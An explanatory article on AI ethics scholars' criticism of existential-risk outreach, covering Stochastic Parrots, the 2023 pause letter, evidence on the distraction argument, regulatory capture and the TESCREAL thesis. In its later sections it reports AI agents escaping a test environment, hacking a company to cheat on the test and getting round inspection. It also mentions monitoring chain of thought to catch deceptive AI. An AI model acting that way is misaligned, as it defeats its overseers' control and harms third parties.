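# AI ethics scholars' objections to existential-risk outreach in machine learning

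## Who are the critics, and what outreach do they object to?

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harms of artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics focus on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants or translates social media posts. Researchers in AI safety try to keep advanced systems reliable and under human control. Many of them fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects, and they have spent years trying to persuade other machine-learning researchers to take it seriously. Since 2022, a group of AI ethics scholars has objected to those efforts in essays, interviews and public statements.

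AI safety and AI ethics have different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what a machine far more intelligent than people might do. They then trace it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned these worries into engineering tasks, such as preventing reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When examining the same failure, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher asks whose values and interests the objective represented.

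Safety research also developed in close contact with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, so they see even a small reduction in the chance of extinction as very valuable. This connection matters to the critics because they distrust the movement as well as its predictions.

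Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two communities are by sorting 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and mapping their co-authorship. By their count, 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about half had matched keywords from both lists. The "safety" category also includes a lot of technical work on robustness, whose authors may have no opinion about extinction, so the gap in co-authorship is real but doesn't show who believes what.

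### The critics and the Google departures

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-founded the nonprofit Black in AI in 2016 and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. After leaving Google, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she now runs. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the Google team with her, later joined the AI company Hugging Face. Emily Bender is a linguistics professor at the University of Washington. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, worked with Gebru and Mitchell at Google, later joined DAIR, and wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender.

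The philosopher Émile P. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about working inside the movement for ten years before becoming a critic, with much of that work on AI safety. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that Gebru and Torres believe are behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks.

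*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that made the group famous, asks whether language models, which are programs trained to predict text, have grown too big. It does not discuss extinction. Bender and her colleagues first object to the carbon emissions. One training procedure emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and they argue that the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit from a large English model. They also object that text from the web overrepresents the people who write most of it, and that developers were collecting more than anyone could document afterwards. They criticize researchers for putting so much effort into beating language tests with systems that, in their view, understood nothing. They call such a system a "stochastic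 parrot" because it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They think it is dangerous largely because people take its fluent text for the words of someone who answers for it. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google around the time of the paper. Gebru told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that the executive Megan Kacholia had instructed her in November to retract it. Gebru said she replied with a six-page document and asked to discuss the matter further, and that Kacholia then asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Gebru's employment ended on December 2. She says Google fired her, but Fortune (2021) reported that Google has insisted she resigned.

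Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) cites a source who said Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, as published, lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a talk of the same title (2021) give Mitchell's real name and list three collaborators who are not named on the paper.

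Gebru concluded from this that technology companies would not regulate themselves. She told MIT Technology Review so, and said that researchers needed sources of money other than corporations and the American military's research agency. She also used Mitchell's phrase "fig leaf" work for ethics research that covers for a company without changing it. She seems to have had the same suspicion two years later, when she turned to safety research and asked who was paying for it.

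### The outreach

The critics object to a broad outreach effort, much of it designed to recruit. In a hiring notice for the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, Oliver Z described the group's aim as a world where most machine-learning researchers know the arguments for risks from AI and "a significant proportion of them" work directly on the problem. Insiders call this kind of outreach field-building.

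The most systematic account of existential-risk outreach from outside the movement is a study that Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began in spring 2022 and published in *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed (2023) explains the method in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*. The team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to effective altruism and longtermism. They also identified the research, fellowships, institutions and community projects that funders were paying for, and described what the money had produced. They were looking for an "epistemic culture", sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term for the practices by which a group makes and spreads knowledge. The study's abstract, hosted by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), lists four sites where this culture reproduces itself: online community-building, forecasting, safety research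 and prize competitions.

Community-building often starts with students. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. The forums include LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives career advice that directs young people towards jobs in the movement's chosen causes, including some at AI companies such as OpenAI.

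Organisations pay professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a given score on a test. Ahmed explains that if a model reaches the score early, some in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than efforts to make it safe, and so as a reason to fund more safety research.

The research covers monitoring for unexpected abilities, alignment (getting a system to act on human values), robustness against rare disasters, and "systemic safety", which includes privacy and algorithmic bias, both ordinary concerns of AI ethics. Some of the money reached academics with no tie to the movement. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used a grant from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. They treated it like any other grant and didn't ask what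 ideological project lay behind it.

The outreach came closest to ordinary machine-learning academics through prize competitions. Ahmed reports prize pools of up to $1 million and, separately, a trend towards placing competitions inside academic computer science conferences, but she does not say that the million-dollar prizes were offered at conferences. The conference sums on record are smaller. One issue of the ML Safety Newsletter listed six prizes, including workshop awards for the best papers and for analyses of AI risk. The workshop was held in 2022 at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference in the field, and offered $100,000 in prize money, half of it for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. The Center for AI Safety later ran a competition for safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes, open from March 2024 to February 2025.

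*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes safety workshops as a regular fixture at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, but the organisers of the 2022 workshop believed theirs was the first at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. The practice has continued, and more than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, held just before NeurIPS.

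Ahmed's main objection is that a small, well-funded group could crowd out other ideas of what safety means. She observes that a growing number of newcomers have no attachment to effective altruism but still pass through institutions that effective altruists shaped. She told Hendrix she had met people wearing the movement's branded clothing who said they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

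The study's account of outreach channels is well supported, since the movement's own pages list much the same ones. CAIS's *Field Building* page, for example, advertises workshops, competitions, social events and fellowships. The worry about crowding out is less well supported. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, but by Ahmed's own description it rests largely on texts and funding records, which cannot measure how many researchers changed their minds or what they would have worked on otherwise. The journal issue also had an unusual review process. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers elsewhere had found such work too negative about the community or too sweeping. This may have protected good papers from defensive reviewers, but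 it also meant that most of the reviewers already shared the authors' concerns.

### Gebru's essay of November 2022

Gebru made the first prominent attack on this outreach. She had already criticised longtermism on Twitter, quoting an essay by Torres, but on 30 November 2022 she made the case to general readers in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). Bankman-Fried's exchange had gone bankrupt that month, and reporters were busy with effective altruism's finances, but Gebru wanted them to look at its effect on research. She described the movement as an overwhelmingly white and male group, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, whose ideology was now "driving the research agenda" in AI.

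Her central charge is that the movement was helping to create a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety, which goes further than complaining about misplaced attention. On this view, the prizes and fellowships draw talented people into the project that endangers others. The essay is better read as an attack on the movement's influence than as an argument about probabilities, because a reader could accept the charge without ruling out extinction, and someone who rejects it could still think the movement too powerful.

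Gebru ends the Wired essay with an example of what she would rather see. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, built language technology to help revive te reo Māori and wrote a licence requiring that its data benefit Māori first. She contrasts it with StabilityAI, which she says took artists' work without consent while promising AI for the people. Her example is deliberately small, with a defined use, a community that controls the data, and no attempt to build a general intelligence.

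### The break of 2023

Until March 2023 the dispute had been fairly one-sided, with critics writing about a movement that mostly went on with its work. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The letter opened by claiming that systems of "human-competitive intelligence" could gravely endanger society and humankind, and cited the critics' paper *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Its questions, as reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), ranged from whether to automate away all jobs to whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace people.

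"They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote on Twitter, as NDTV reported. Bender called the letter a "hot mess". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that a citation means only that the cited authors endorse that one sentence, not the whole letter. This is a reasonable rule, but the paper supports only part of the sentence that cites it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors did describe serious risks to society, but they traced them to systems that lack understanding and that people mistake for something more, not to human-competitive intelligence.

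The four listed authors responded jointly to the letter on 31 March. As quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems" to tell real media from synthetic, and said they had proposed such things in 2021. This slightly overstates their earlier position on watermarking, since *Stochastic Parrots* had only asked whether it could be done. They rejected the "fearmongering and AI hype" around the proposals and the attention to imagined digital minds. They were not surprised that a longtermist organisation had written such a letter, but they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it.

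In the summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* page, they attribute the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and also ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium as evidence that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the statement, at least as it applies to the best-known people on the ethics side.

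Mitchell spoke to Reuters separately and raised a practical objection, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She made the distraction argument, that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of present harms, when she said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us ..."

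Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, disagreed with it for a different reason. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She took the possibility of catastrophe seriously rather than dismissing it as science fiction, so the critics do not all hold the same position.

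The dispute also involved the institute's funding. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not an attempt to slow a competitor. He also said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by its contents and said that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

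Two months later, on 30 May 2023, Hendrycks's organisation published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi, 2023), including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The pause letter had at least mentioned jobs and propaganda, and had asked companies to pause some training. The new statement did neither, so the heads of two leading laboratories could sign it and continue training their models.

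## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Four weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper written in reply, counts the editors among critics who want to set the subject aside or relegate it to the distant future. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, had already said that stories about superintelligence, while important, could distract from pressing current issues.

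The distraction argument contains several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Extinction talk takes up public attention. Hanna and Bender argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023, and Hanna was still arguing it in CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), a podcast episode from American University. Surveys and counts of news stories could test it.
- It takes research money and talented people. Gebru's 2022 essay said so about AI research, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said so about resources in general. The evidence would be in grant records and researchers' careers.
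- It steers law towards what companies prefer. This is a charge of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, and Gebru makes it often. Testing it means comparing the rules companies wanted with the rules they got, and finding out why they got them.
- It shifts blame from companies to machines. Gebru makes this claim too, and the test is whom courts, regulators and the press hold responsible when something goes wrong.

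Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral version of the argument that depends much less on data. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that AI systems already put low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others at risk. She argues that if society waits for a threat that also covers "the most privileged person in the entire world", it implies that everyone else's injuries don't matter until then.

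Gebru's account of an exchange with Elon Musk illustrates Whittaker's objection. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. His reasoning ranks a disaster that leaves some people alive below one that could kill everyone, no matter how many people the first kills.

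One reply to Whittaker is that extinction would kill marginalised people too, and that nobody has to wait, since a government can restrict face recognition now while preparing for more dangerous systems. This answers the complaint about waiting but not the one about ranking. A longtermist may well value a small cut in extinction risk more than a large cut in discrimination, and Whittaker would presumably object to that even if the risk were real, so a survey can't settle their disagreement.

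### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

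Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They came to suspect that people were confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right about the public, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05 before they call an effect real.

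| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of reading about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
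| Impact if they occurred | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, although only one is significant. A critic would point to the negative one: in May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. A calculation from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that the June data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points out of ten. The paper's title is therefore slightly too strong, but its text reports only that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more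 likely to do so.

An experiment in which people read five headlines in one sitting exposes them to far less than three years of news coverage does. Rating scales also let people say they are worried about every risk, whereas editors have to choose which stories to run. A newspaper that runs a story on extinction may drop one about a biased welfare algorithm, and the experiment cannot detect this because the researchers supply the headlines.

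Lennard (2026) wrote *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* in September, days after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had urged a slowdown in AI development. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing of the warnings suspicious because opposition to those harms was growing across party lines, including mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. But that opposition had grown during three years of prominent extinction warnings, which is rough evidence that the warnings did not distract the public very thoroughly over the longer run.

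The experiments did not test effects on funding, legislation or academic careers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted. It discusses Hoes and Gilardi alongside Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since people may stay worried about bias while the officials who set agendas neglect it.

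### The argument about institutions, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to test the institutional claims. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is partly a reply from one side of the dispute. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from press articles and don't attribute all of it to any one critic.

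On their reconstruction, the first premise is that extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The other premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

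Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the boom then made people worry. Executives are also prominent in policy discussions, but they were prominent long before anyone listened to warnings about AI, and the tobacco and energy industries typically played down their dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that companies' public statements consistently focus on the future. Their example is Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

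They argue that politicians had not lost interest in present harms either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

In their view, the argument fails mainly because its defenders haven't shown that extinction talk causes these effects, and also because it treats attention as a fixed quantity. They concede that some distraction is possible. A company could talk only about abstract future systems and openly play down current harms, or a legislature could impose duties that begin only when AI reaches some future level of ability.

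The objection about causation is a good one, but later events have weakened some of its evidence. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues also thought it would be risky for companies to push the conversation towards future dangers, because frightened politicians would regulate them sooner. In September 2026 several of the most powerful chief executives in the industry took that risk. The objection's logic also has a gap, because a critic doesn't need all four effects and could drop the claim about investment while still holding that extinction talk distorts law.

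### Money and talent

The data on funding are limited, but they mostly count against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late 2023 analysis of search interest and grants by someone who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety side. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics, gave Gebru's institute DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, when extinction was widely covered in the news, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

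Google searches showed a similar pattern. After allowing for general interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence, because many things could affect both kinds of search at once, and the analysis ended only months after the 2023 letters.

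Growing grants also don't show that AI ethics kept its share of total funding. But the two fields have rather different funders. Donors who came to AI through effective altruism might never have funded an institute like DAIR, in which case their spending on safety research took no money from AI ethics. Both fields can apply for public research money, however, so safety research could draw that funding away from AI ethics.

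AI ethics and AI safety seem more likely to compete for talent than for anything else. Both fields recruit from computer science departments, and a doctoral student usually writes one thesis. No study seems to have followed students long enough to show what those who chose safety would otherwise have done.

### Regulatory capture

Gebru's recent interviews are mostly about law and money. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Democracy Now!'s summary of her 1 October 2026 appearance, outlines her argument that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She argues that they also lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws".

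A White House signing two days earlier fits this description well. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that President Trump and a group of executives, including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Voluntary standards are self-regulation almost by definition, and these were signed about two weeks after the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. It is less clear whether the fear produced the standards, because an administration friendly to the industry might have offered the same terms without any talk of extinction.

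There is also evidence against the capture claim. When Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, he said it might burden California's AI companies, which would be a strange reason if the industry as a whole had wanted such laws. A large company could still prefer strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the details of each proposal matter. Some warnings also come from people who are leaving AI companies. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports on a researcher who quit because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. It is hard to see how his resignation helped the company's lobbying.

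Gebru gave Duran a broader account of the companies' motives, which he published in November. She thinks the warnings carry a coded message that there will be a utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were stepping up this rhetoric because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell the shares. Her theory is difficult to test because the warnings count as self-interested whether or not the sale goes ahead. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen during the September warnings, which counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings work as advertising, at least in the short run.

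Even so, lawmakers may be neglecting older problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a federal government racing to regulate frontier AI with shortcuts and quick fixes, though it never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud computing and data brokers. This looks like the pattern the distraction argument predicts, but they date the neglect back decades, long before politicians discussed extinction. They also see a danger in relying on laws written for other industries and purposes, which is in tension with Gebru's confidence in existing law.

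### Who gets the blame?

The newsletter profile *Warnings Ignored* reports Gebru's view that once people describe AI as an autonomous superintelligence, those who design, fund and profit from it can absolve themselves of responsibility. It quotes her as saying, "We are asking the machine to be ethical." In a September 2026 Truthout op-ed, Talia Ringer similarly complained about AI companies that "launder responsibility" for tools they created. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* supports part of this argument, warning that organisations can overstate their systems' independence and so hide the human decisions behind them.

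In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face as part of an effort to cheat on the test. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites an outside investigation which found that around 700 agents took part in the attack. Slabe proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm caused by AI agents, which keeps the focus on the company in a case that could easily have been told as a story about machines acting on their own.

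The opinion piece shows that someone can take the autonomy of these systems seriously and still blame the company, though one piece can't show how courts will rule. Public warnings could even weaken a company's legal position, since an executive who has said that the technology might escape human control will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. But Slabe's call for a new offence suggests that the laws Gebru wants to enforce may not cover every case.

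### Do the two concerns have to compete?

Work on present harms and work on extinction risk sometimes compete for effort. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes bias and toxicity from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. An engineer who spends a month on that task has a month less for work on extinction risk. Even then, shifting effort to extinction risk is a mistake only if the risk is too small to deserve it. Critics who call the subject a distraction have usually already decided that it is, so the argument tends to return to the size of the risk.

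In other cases the two concerns support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. Dori-Hacohen made a similar point to Reuters about nuclear war and climate change. If this is right, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate the size of the effect.

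The overlap is clearest in military AI. Lennard's article includes the charge that the story of apocalypse or redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". Anthropic is an awkward example for her because Amodei is one of the chief executives she criticises, yet his company openly fought the government over weapons. According to *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 because the company would not allow its product to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

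Google, by contrast, agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal from inside the company and quit after Google signed it. In July he published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in which he calls the contract's ethical language non-binding.

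Turner objects to Google's military contract mainly because of present harms from weapons and surveillance, but in an appendix to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* he says that it also bears on existential risk. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive AI is to read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Google's staff can't read it inside a secured military data centre, and Turner expects that by default the military won't have trained people to do so. A rogue system there would face weak oversight and be close to powerful decision-makers. Another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, also resigned over military contracts, but Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that the resignation had nothing to do with fears of an AI apocalypse.

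Turner's account gives the critics some support. He says well-known people who had warned about AI for years took no visible action when Google was about to sign a deal. He is especially disappointed in Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had given hundreds of talks against autonomous weapons but, Turner says, fell silent about a real deal. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration is part of the reason, which is a different explanation from distraction.

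## Do the warnings share an ideology with the race to build AGI?

Gebru and Torres object to the origins of extinction warnings as well as their effects. They argue that the people who warn about AGI and those racing to build it belong to one movement, whose ideas descend from eugenics. They began calling it TESCREAL, an acronym, in 2023 and published the full argument, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in *First Monday* in April 2024. The Princeton study of outreach appeared in the same issue, and contributors to the issue reviewed one another's papers.

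In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that they needed the acronym to save space because they kept having to list the same affiliations when writing about influential people in AI. Torres describes Nick Bostrom, for example, as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, is a close colleague of the leading cosmist, has strong ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. The definitions and dates below mostly follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper.

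| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something "posthuman" | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake people and transform history | Word coined in 1991 |
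| Cosmism (modern) | Posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | The LessWrong blog, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
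| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Word coined in 2017 |

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres first object that the builders of AGI don't agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who popularised the term, wanted a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Engineers normally test a product against the job it is supposed to do, which they can't do for a system meant to do every job. Gebru and Torres call such a system unscoped and conclude that it is unsafe. One of their examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism,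 and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

They then ask why anyone would want to build such a thing, and they answer with history. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted people he considered fit to have more children and people he considered unfit to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people on the basis of this idea from 1909 to 1979. Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

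Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. In the second wave, genetic engineering and other new technologies promised to change people within a single generation, without controlling who had children with whom. Modern transhumanism belongs to this wave, and they treat the wish to build AGI as its continuation. Goertzel and Pennachin edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Goertzel said his aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a subtle link to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

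They give four reasons for treating the seven movements as one bundle. The movements share ancestors and members. They promise paradise and warn of apocalypse. They carry on the discriminatory attitudes of the first eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ. And very rich men support them. Peter Thiel, for example, gave more than $1.6 million to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and invested early in DeepMind. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within about a year of its founding.

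The paper's argument ends with the harm done. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Investors walked away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres argue that companies can cause these harms while calling themselves "AI safety" organisations that protect humanity's future. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI.

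### Can anyone test a system with no defined job?

The strength of the engineering argument does not depend on the history of Galton's eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025) reaches a similar recommendation by asking how a research field should choose its goals. It identifies several "traps" that make this choice harder and argues that the AGI narrative worsens each of them.

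Gebru often leaves the history out too. Moskovitz (2026) quotes her September interview with *Wired*, in which she mocked the idea of models going rogue by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and builders have to get permits. In a June interview, *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she said that AI researchers were neglecting basic practices such as proper documentation and keeping training data out of their tests.

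This is a strong argument against any company that declares a general system safe without saying for what, but a weaker argument that nobody can test such a system at all. A developer doesn't have to list every use of a model to check whether it will help someone write malware, and a hospital can try the same model on one task before relying on it. These tests still leave gaps. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a test environment. That incident also weakens the comparison with bridges, because AI agents, unlike bridges, can act to get around an inspection.

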